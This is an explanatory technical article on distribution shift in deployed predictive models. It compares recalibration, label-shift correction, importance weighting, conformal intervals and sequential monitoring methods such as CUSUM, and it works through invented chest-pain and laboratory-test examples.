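# Domain shift in deployed machine learning: monitoring and recalibration compared with invariant-feature methods

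## What happens when data change after deployment

A predictive machine-learning model is a function that developers fit to past cases and then apply to new ones. It uses the known facts of a case (the inputs, X) to predict something unknown (the outcome, Y), such as whether an email is spam, a borrower will default, or a patient has a disease. The method relies on new cases coming from the same statistical source as the old ones, but after deployment they often don't. Spammers reword their emails, hospitals buy new equipment, and patient populations change from year to year. Accuracy then tends to fall, which can go unnoticed because the model's outputs look much the same as before.

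A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one span of years. Domain shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and the one in use. Many authors call it "dataset shift", a name that goes back to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection of essays edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Statisticians had long worked on parts of the problem under separate names (James Heckman's correction for biased samples dates from 1974). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of a single term, covariate shift, including one from a member of their own team. The general definition has lasted better, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early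 Indicator*, a study from December 2025, uses it unchanged. The division of remedies into reactive and proactive ones follows Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria's 2019 article in *Biostatistics* on shift in medical models. Reactive remedies correct the model after the data have changed, while proactive ones aim to build a model whose performance the change will not harm.

### One distribution, two factorisations

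The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

In the left-hand split, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome for a given input, which a model is trained to estimate. In the right-hand split, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X | Y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with the outcome and among cases without it. The standard kinds of shift occur when one factor in a split changes and the other stays fixed.

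Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for someone who smokes exactly as before. Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, the amount of spam might double while each spam email still reads like the old ones.

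Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input now carries a different probability. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), because P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X) by Bayes' rule. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by defining concept shift according to the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the outcome, concept shift means that P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. If the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, it means that P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. In practice, the term is best reserved for changes that the frequency of the outcome cannot explain.

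### Ranking and probability

A model that predicts probabilities can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, one in ten patients given a 10% probability of disease should have it, and likewise for every other probability.

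The two columns show the probabilities for six invented patients before and after a blood analyser starts to read low. Each probability in the second column is half its value in the first.

| Patient | Has the disease | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
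| F | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |

There are nine ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the model ranks eight of them correctly. Its one error is placing C above D. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, in both columns, since halving every probability doesn't change their order. But the probabilities in the first column add up to 3.0 cases, which matches the three that occurred, while those in the second add up to only 1.5. Six patients are far too few to test calibration properly, but the example shows how the fault can affect treatment. Doctors who treat everyone above 0.5 would have treated A, B and C before the fault and nobody after it, even though the AUROC did not change.

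AUROC can change while calibration does not, and vice versa, because they depend on different factors of the joint distribution. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives short proofs of this. AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among the sick and among the healthy, which P(X | Y) determines, so pure label shift does not change it. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under pure covariate shift, provided that the new cases fall within the range of the training data.

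### One model, three changes

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to estimate the probability that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. The model's two inputs are whether the patient is over 70 and whether a blood test is positive for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In the training data, half the patients are over 70. Heart attacks occur in 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones, or 20% overall. In both age groups, the test is positive in 80% of patients with a heart attack and 10% of those without.

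We can calculate the model's probabilities by counting patients. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are over 70. Among those 500, 150 are having a heart attack, of whom 120 test positive, and 350 are not, of whom 35 test positive. So a patient over 70 with a positive test has a 77% risk (120/155) of having a heart attack. The table shows the model's probabilities, which never change, and the true risks after each of three separate changes at the hospital.

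| | Model, and truth in training | Older patients arrive | Disease half as common | New laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, negative | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Over 70, negative | 9% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Under 70, positive | 47% | 47% | 28% | 26% |
| Over 70, positive | 77% | 77% | 60% | 58% |
| Cases per 1,000, from the model's probabilities | 200 | 260 | 153 | 307 |
| Cases per 1,000, actual | 200 | 260 | 100 | 200 |
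| AUROC | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.891 | 0.875 |

The first change is a covariate shift: a retirement community opens nearby, and the share of patients over 70 rises from 50% to 80%. Heart attacks become more common, but every predicted probability is still correct, so a rise in the outcome rate does not by itself mean label shift. The AUROC drops a little because most patients are now in the same age group, which makes age less useful for distinguishing between them. Someone monitoring only the AUROC might try to fix a model that doesn't need fixing.

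That result holds only if the model includes the input that changed. Had the developers left out age, a positive test would have meant a 67% risk before the change and 74% after it, and a harmless covariate shift would have looked like concept shift. The model must also be accurate for the patients who have become common. Storkey gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, which may fit tolerably across the whole range but badly in the region where the new cases fall. Kellis points out in *Lecture 14* of an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare that no amount of training data will help if it includes no patients of the new kind.

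Next, suppose that heart attacks become half as common among the patients who come in, but patients with heart attacks look the same as before, and so do patients without them. This is label shift. The odds of a heart attack fall from 200:800 to 100:900, which multiplies every patient's odds by 4/9. An older patient with a positive test goes from odds of 3.4 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, or from 77% to 60%. Because the factor is the same for everyone, the model still ranks patients in the same order, but every probability it gives is too high. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite chest X-ray models that failed to carry over to hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. When incidence changes, they recommend recalibrating the model, and retraining it if necessary.

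The laboratory's change is worse. It introduces a more sensitive troponin test, which is positive in 95% of heart attacks but also in 30% of other patients. Heart attacks are as common as before, but the probability that a patient with a positive result is having one has changed, which is concept shift. (Storkey reserves "domain shift" for changes in measurement like this one, a much narrower sense than the one used here.) The numbers are invented, but Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar change in real tests. Older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, whereas the newer high-sensitivity ones can be positive in a variety of settings.

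In the last two columns of the table, an older patient who tests positive has nearly the same chance of having a heart attack, 60% in one and 58% in the other. A hospital that tracked only how many positive patients turn out to have heart attacks could therefore hardly tell a rarer disease from a new test. The number of positive tests would distinguish the two, because it falls from 240 per 1,000 in training to 170 when the disease becomes half as common and rises to 430 with the new test.

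It is less certain how closely real models follow this arithmetic. Van Amsterdam argues that models for prognosis, which work from causes such as age towards a later outcome, should mostly meet covariate shift, and that models for diagnosis, which work back from symptoms, should mostly meet label shift. AUROC should then vary more for prognostic models. In 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no measure of calibration, so they could not test the half of the prediction that concerns calibration. Many real models also mix the two kinds of input, as the chest-pain model does with age and troponin.

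### Correcting the model, or preparing it

No method can cope with every shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) states that without assumptions about how training and use differ, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. Kellis gives the extreme case of a new domain in which every diagnosis is the opposite of what it would have been in the old one. Any remedy therefore depends on an assumption that something stays the same, and this assumption differs between reactive and proactive remedies.

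Reactive methods rely on the near future resembling the recent past. Staff monitor the model by repeatedly checking its inputs, outputs or errors, with a rule for when to raise an alarm. When an alarm is raised, they update the model. An update is any change made to restore performance, and *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) describes a range from simple recalibration to full retraining. Recalibration uses recent data to adjust only the output probabilities, while retraining fits the whole model again. In the chest-pain example, the hospital would compare the 307 predicted cases per 1,000 with the 200 actual cases, identify the new test as the cause, and refit the model.

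Recalibration requires, above all, recent outcomes. A heart attack is known within days, but complete outcomes for a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk take ten years to collect. Until the model is recalibrated, patients get the wrong probabilities or the hospital switches the model off. In April 2020, for example, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many.

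Proactive methods intervene earlier, in training. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and picks the model f with the lowest average error,

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n training cases and takes no account of which domain each came from. Anything that predicts the outcome in the pool will lower this average, including things that predict it by local accident. Finlayson and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that had come to depend on the make of the X-ray scanner and the date of the order; when researchers compared images matched on such details, its performance dropped significantly. The scanner is a spurious feature: it predicts the outcome in the training domains but not reliably elsewhere. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the outcome is the same in every domain considered. The proactive aim is to find invariant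 features and rely on them alone, and the assumption is that what held across the training domains will hold in the next one.

Invariant-feature methods need labelled data from several domains that differ in the same ways as the data seen after deployment. For example, such a method might be trained on chest-pain records from some hospitals that use an old test and others that use a new one. Among older patients with a positive result, the risk of a heart attack is 77% at some hospitals and 58% at others, while the risks by age group alone are 10% and 30% everywhere. A strict method would keep age and discard the test. The resulting model stays calibrated without monitoring when the laboratory changes its assay, but its AUROC is 0.656, compared with 0.875 for a model that the hospital refits to the new test. It also has no protection against changes that were absent from its training domains.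 If heart attacks become half as common, the true risks by age group fall to 5% and 16%, but the model still predicts 10% and 30%. This example favours refitting because the stable input is the weak one. The loss in AUROC would be small where the stable inputs carry most of the information.

Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains to do well on a new one from which no data are available. Domain adaptation adjusts the model to a target domain using data from that domain, often without outcomes. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo and colleagues (2022) tried both on intensive-care records. They present proactive methods as a complement to monitoring and updating.

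Adaptation falls between the two approaches because it needs recent data but not recent outcomes. A standard technique for covariate shift weights each training case by how much more common its inputs are in the new domain. If patients over 70 go from 50% to 80% of the total, each older patient in the training data counts 1.6 times and each younger one 0.4 times. Storkey argues that this helps only when the model is too simple to fit the whole range of inputs, since a model that already has P(Y | X) right has nothing to gain. The weights become unstable when some kinds of patient are rare in training, and they don't correct for the laboratory's new test. A jump from 240 to 430 positive results per 1,000 could come from a new assay or from a surge in heart attacks, and telling these apart requires either outcomes or confirmation from the laboratory.

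## What recalibration can repair, in theory

Recalibration replaces a model's probability p with an adjusted probability g(p). Methods differ in how flexible g can be and in whether choosing it requires recent outcomes.

### Fitting a correction to recent outcomes

Most recalibration formulas work on log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logits. The simplest form of logistic recalibration adds one number, the intercept a, to every logit:

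logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

The usual choice of a is the value that makes the recent outcomes most probable, which also makes the adjusted probabilities add up to the number of cases that occurred. In the chest-pain example, after the laboratory changed its test, an intercept of −0.95 lowers the predicted total from 307 heart attacks per 1,000 patients to the actual 200. It also changes the model's four probabilities from 2%, 9%, 47% and 77% to 1%, 4%, 26% and 57%. These are close to the true risks of 1%, 3%, 26% and 58%, so this single adjustment repairs nearly all the damage from the concept shift.

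That is partly luck. The new test happened to multiply everyone's odds by a similar factor, about 0.3 after a negative result and 0.4 after a positive one. Other faults also change how widely the probabilities spread, and for those the formula needs a slope, b:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

A fitted slope below 1 means that the model's probabilities were too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities were too moderate, as with the blood analyser that halved the scores of six patients. An intercept of 1.30 alone restores the total of three cases, but patient A gets 0.75 instead of the original 0.90, and patient F gets 0.16 instead of 0.10. With an intercept of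 2.0 and a slope of 1.5, they get about 0.85 and 0.08.

Temperature scaling is the common choice for neural networks. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T first:

p′ₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two classes, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with a slope of 1/T and no intercept, so it can't correct a model whose probabilities are too high for everyone.

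Isotonic regression does without a formula for g. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error,

Σ (yᵢ − g(pᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is 1 if case i had the outcome and 0 if not. To compute it, sort the cases by score and take each outcome as a first estimate. Wherever a case has a lower estimate than the case before it, merge the two and give both their average, and repeat until nothing is out of order. From lowest score to highest, the six patients' outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the middle two are out of order, so the adjusted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Nobody should tell a patient that her risk is exactly zero on the strength of two earlier patients, and this is the price of so flexible a method.

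Each method's sampling error shows how much labelled data it needs. The standard error of the intercept is about 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), so the number of outcomes matters more than the number of patients. If the model gives everyone a risk of around 10%, 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the outcome, are enough to estimate the odds to within a factor of about 1.2 with 95% confidence. With 100 patients and 10 outcomes, that factor rises to 1.9. Estimating a slope or a temperature also requires a range of scores. If the logits have a standard deviation of 1, 100 outcomes are enough to estimate the slope to within about ±0.2. Isotonic regression estimates each step of its curve only from the cases on that step. A step where the risk is 10% needs about 220 cases for a margin of four percentage points, so ten such steps need more than 2,000.

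*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) provides some evidence on this trade-off. Isotonic regression gave better calibration than temperature scaling on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four sets of medical images. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since one medical set had only 780 images, though another had 109,309.

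### Why the ranking does not improve

Recalibration has a limit that more data cannot remove. Let S₁ be the score of a random case with the outcome and S₀ the score of a random case without it. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ · P(S₁ = S₀).

Suppose that g is strictly increasing, which means that g(u) > g(v) whenever u > v. Now take any pair of cases. If the case with the outcome had the higher score before, it still has the higher score after the adjustment. If it had the lower score, it still has the lower one, and equal scores stay equal. Every pair therefore contributes exactly what it did before, and the AUROC cannot change. The proof covers logistic recalibration with any positive slope, and temperature scaling with two classes. (With three or more classes, temperature scaling never changes which class a given case ranks first, but it can change which of two cases has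 the higher probability of a class.)

For example, suppose the hospital's troponin analyser breaks and returns a positive result for half of all patients at random. A patient's risk now depends only on age, and is 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. But the model still predicts a higher risk for a younger patient with a positive result (47%) than for an older patient with a negative one (9%). Its AUROC falls to 0.578, and logistic recalibration does not change it. A refitted model would ignore the test and use only age, which would raise the AUROC to 0.656.

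Isotonic regression can partly correct the ranking. Its g may be flat in places rather than strictly increasing, and here it gives both misplaced groups a probability of 20%. Because ties count as half, the AUROC rises to 0.617. But isotonic regression cannot rank the older patients above the younger ones. To do that, the hospital would have to adjust the probabilities using something other than the score, for instance with a separate correction for each age group, which is already a partial refit.

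Knowing the type of shift is therefore not enough to tell whether recalibration will work. The new laboratory test and the broken analyser are both concept shifts, but only the new test left the four groups of patients in the right order.

### A new prevalence, with or without labels

Under label shift a hospital can correct the probabilities without waiting for outcomes, provided that it knows how common the disease has become. Write π for the prevalence in training. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

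P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Label shift leaves P(X | Y) alone, so the first factor on the right stays the same and only the second one changes. If the new prevalence is π′, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

If a model is trained where 10% of patients have a disease and used where 5% do, the prior odds of disease fall from 0.111 to 0.053, so each patient's odds are multiplied by 0.474. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.429, which become 0.203, or a probability of about 0.17. On the logit scale, this correction is an intercept of −0.75, which the hospital can calculate without fitting it to data. The calculation requires scores that were already calibrated; if the model was overconfident in training, it will still be overconfident after the correction.

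Often nobody knows the new prevalence, but the model's own error rates make it possible to estimate it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, set out the general method, and acknowledge that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had used the same estimator in 2002 and epidemiologists as early as 1966. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not. If the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so do both rates. The share of all patients whom the classifier flags, q, is then

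q = sensitivity · π′ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π′),

and solving for the prevalence gives

π′ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The old troponin test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. When it flagged 24% of patients, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. When heart attacks became half as common, the test flagged 17% of patients, and the formula correctly gives 10%.

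For many classes, Lipton and colleagues put the error rates in a table, called a confusion matrix, and solve one equation per class. The training data must contain every class that occurs later, and the classifier must be able to tell the classes apart. With two classes, the second condition means that sensitivity and specificity must not add up to 1, and the estimate is already poor when their sum is close to 1. If 24% of a sample of 1,000 patients are flagged, the margin of error on that share is about 2.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 gives a margin of 3.8 points on the prevalence. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the divisor is 0.1 and the margin is 26 points. The formula can also give impossible values, such as a prevalence of −3% if the troponin test came back positive for only 8% of patients. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero.

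The problem is worse if the label-shift assumption is false. After the laboratory introduced its more sensitive test, 43% of patients tested positive. The formula still uses the old test's error rates, so it gives a prevalence of 47% when the true figure is 20%. Adjusting to that estimate would multiply everyone's odds by 3.6 and raise the predicted risk for an older patient with a positive test from 77% to 92%, when her true risk is 58%. The intercept fitted to outcomes correctly lowered the same probabilities.

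Adjusting a model for a change in prevalence can make its probabilities wrong even when the prevalence estimate is correct. When the retirement community opened, 28% of patients tested positive, from which the formula correctly estimates a prevalence of 26%. But this was a covariate shift, so the model's probabilities needed no correction. Applying one would raise the same patient's probability from 77% to 83%.

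Lipton and colleagues propose a check that needs no outcomes, which is to weight the training cases to match the estimated prevalence and then compare their inputs with the new ones. After the change of test, a prevalence of 47% would imply that 58% of patients are over 70, but only 50% are. A sample of 1,000 patients would be enough to show that gap. The check works only if the model has inputs that can imply different prevalences. If the troponin result were the only input, some prevalence would almost always fit the data perfectly.

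### Making old cases stand in for new ones

Under covariate shift, old labelled cases still carry the right outcomes, only in the wrong proportions. Reweighting them puts the proportions right, and the usual name for this is importance weighting. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and the average loss on new cases equals the weighted average on old ones:

E_new[loss] = E_old[w(X) · loss].

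This holds because the old average counts each input in proportion to P_old(x), which the denominator of the weight cancels. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The same weights work for recalibration. The hospital fits the intercept and slope to old outcomes, but weights each case by w(x) so that inputs count in proportion to how often they now occur. Developers can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, because the odds it gives that an input is new are proportional to w(x). Lipton and colleagues caution that weights obtained by logistic regression are not guaranteed to be correct.

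The cancellation requires P_old(x) to be above zero wherever P_new(x) is. If the old data include nobody over 70, there are no older patients to count more often, so the weighted average leaves them out however many the hospital now treats. A model can still produce a probability for them by extrapolating from younger patients, but reweighting provides no check on that extrapolation.

Problems begin before the old cases run out entirely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for how many unweighted cases a weighted sample is worth:

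effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If half of 1,000 patients in the old data are over 70 and the share rises to 80%, the reweighted sample is as informative as 735 unweighted patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 are over 70, each of them gets a weight of 80 and the sample is as informative as 16. Lipton and colleagues remark that the bias of an unweighted model may be preferable to so much variance. A failed correction is therefore also weak evidence about what has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models that grade text, does not treat the failure of one set of estimated weights as enough to conclude that P(Y | X) has changed.

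### Intervals with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, leaves the model's output unchanged and puts a range around it. For a model that predicts a number, such as a patient's length of stay, the method can use 99 labelled cases that played no part in training. It records the size of the model's error on each case and finds the 90th smallest. The interval for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus that error. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The interval will then contain the true value 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model is, though a bad model will give wide intervals.

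The argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues correct this by weighting each recorded error by the importance weight of its case. Instead of the 90th smallest error, they take the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new case, with its own weight w(x) and an error treated as infinite because it is still unknown. If the new case's inputs were so rare before that its weight exceeds 10% of the total, the interval becomes infinitely wide. This would happen to every patient over 70 if only 5 of 1,000 recorded cases were over 70 and 80% of new patients are. An infinite interval cannot guide treatment, but it does show that the old data are too limited to support a finite 90% interval for that patient.

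"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, over 5,000 random splits and with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time when the researchers resampled the test cases to create one. Weighting the calibration data with the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves, whereas a hospital would have to estimate them.

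Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no weights and make no assumption at all about how the data change. They start from a target miss rate α, say 0.1, and after each case they change the rate αₜ that they use to set the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. They set the step size γ to 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

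The guarantee has a short proof. If αₜ falls below 0 the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, and if αₜ rises above 1 the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ always turns back and never goes further than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. Since αₜ moves by γ times the gap between α and errₜ at every step, those gaps can't add up to very much. After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

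(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

This bound holds for any data, but it is loose at first. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, it allows a miss rate of up to 28% over the first 1,000 cases, and between 8% and 12% over the first 10,000. It also limits only the average miss rate, so intervals that were sometimes infinite and sometimes empty could satisfy it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes it as weaker than the ordinary guarantee.

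Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in the prices of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. During the 2008 financial crisis, the coverage of ordinary intervals for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, strayed far from 90%, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to it. Stock prices suit the method because each day's outcome is known before the next interval is due.

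### Corrections that predate the shift

Every method that uses outcomes works best with outcomes from after the shift. Developers often have none, and calibrate the model once, before release. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of how well such a correction works later, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They fitted temperature scaling on clean data and tested it on distorted data. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In a set of 37 million online advertisements from the company Criteo, used to predict clicks, they replaced some of the category labels at random.

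Their results include the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving larger bins more weight. An ECE of zero is perfect. The table shows the median over the shifted versions of each dataset. An "ensemble" here averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

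| Median ECE under shift | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On images, the old correction was still better than no correction, although its error grew as the distortion got stronger, and ensembles did better. On the advertisements, it made calibration worse.

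The networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested were overconfident, and a shift made them more so, but Hekler and colleagues found that several newer image models are underconfident on clean data. Temperature scaling corrects this very well on clean data, where it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But distortion tends to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which reduces underconfidence without any correction. If temperature scaling has already raised the model's confidence, distortion can make it overconfident. At the two strongest levels of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE on images obscured by cloud, which was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it.

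These experiments tested corrections that were never updated. None of them tried recalibrating on recent outcomes, so they are not an argument against it. For hospital models whose calibration drifts over the years, the purpose of recalibrating is to keep the correction up to date. The experiments do count against treating calibration as something to finish before release.

Adding unrelated images to the data used to fit the early correction may make it more durable. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of scanner or hospital population. When fitting the correction, they added about one unrelated picture of a texture for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration after the shift on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling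 with the extra pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Presumably the textures make the correction lower the model's confidence more, though the study doesn't establish why the method works. Calibration on unshifted data often got worse, and for ensembles the pictures often worsened calibration after the shift as well. Fitting the temperature on several domains would be more direct, but Roschewitz and colleagues consider it impractical because those domains would have to include the kind of shift that comes later. Calibration in several domains at once can also be a goal of training, as a route to invariant features.

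## What monitoring can guarantee, in theory

A hospital can recalibrate a model only after somebody notices that its probabilities are wrong. This is hard to notice because outcomes vary by chance even when the probabilities are correct. A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. A guarantee against one of these errors does not protect against the other, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would avoid all false alarms but miss every real problem.

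### One check, and then one every week

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%, but the true rate is 7%. The hospital wants a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is right and an 80% chance of catching this particular error (the test's power). The number of labelled cases it needs, meaning patients whose outcome is known, is

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

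With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.07, the hospital needs 716 cases. The model predicts about 72 outcomes among these patients, the true rate produces about 50, and the test raises an alarm at 55 or fewer. Smaller errors take far more cases to detect, about 3,000 if the true rate were 8.5%.

This calculation is for a single test. If the hospital ran a new 5% test on each week's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the data since launch lowers this to about 32%, because successive tests then share most of their cases, but the chance still approaches certainty as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the effect of repeated testing by simulation. They used an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The share of runs with an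 error stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at any given sample size, but soon passed 10% when they checked it after each new case.

The obvious fix is to divide the 5% among the looks. With 52 looks, each test gets about 0.1%, and a single look then needs about 1,600 cases for the same power. This makes each test stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between looks. The 5% is also used up after a year unless later looks get ever smaller shares.

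### Control charts

Control charts come from factory quality control and were built for repeated looks. In a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, each new case changes a running score, which can never fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ).

To detect a fall from 10% to 7%, the hospital sets the step sₜ to the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the patient's result at a 7% rate divided by its probability at 10%. The step is ln(0.07/0.10) = −0.357 for a patient with the outcome and ln(0.93/0.90) = +0.033 for a patient without it, so one patient with the outcome cancels about eleven without. If the true rate is 10%, the score loses 0.006 per patient on average and keeps dropping back to zero. If the rate is 7%, it gains 0.0055 per patient on average and eventually crosses the hospital's chosen threshold.

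With a threshold of 5, standard approximations give about one false alarm per 25,000 patients and an average detection delay of about 750 patients. At 100 patients a week, that is nearly five years between false alarms and under two months to detect the fault. The average delay is close to the single test's 716 patients, but individual delays vary a lot.

The chart above would miss a rise in the true rate. To detect one, the hospital needs a second chart with the signs reversed. The chart also assumes that the earlier rate is known. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts CUSUM to clinical models whose initial performance has to be estimated and whose alerts may change the outcomes. In *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues extend CUSUM to outcomes that take time to appear and try the method on a Dutch register of joint replacements.

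### Betting against the model

The hospital can also limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of up to 20% and bets against its own model. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the model is wrong, and multiplies it by 0.875 whenever the model is right. If the true error rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 · 1.5 + 0.8 · 0.875 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower error rate, the stake shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake in either case has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, no matter how often staff check it.

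If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 110 cases. Smaller rises take longer to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows in a more general setting. A rise to 25% takes about 400 cases to detect, even with the best multipliers.

CUSUM works in nearly the same way, except that the hospital tops the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below that. The logarithm of the stake is then a CUSUM score. The top-up matters a great deal when a model works well at first. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 15%, a stake without top-ups has shrunk to about e⁻⁵³. If the error rate then jumped to 30%, the stake would take almost 1,900 more cases to get back to 1. Topping up avoids this delay, but it also makes a false alarm inevitable sooner or later, so the guarantee can only cover the average time until one.

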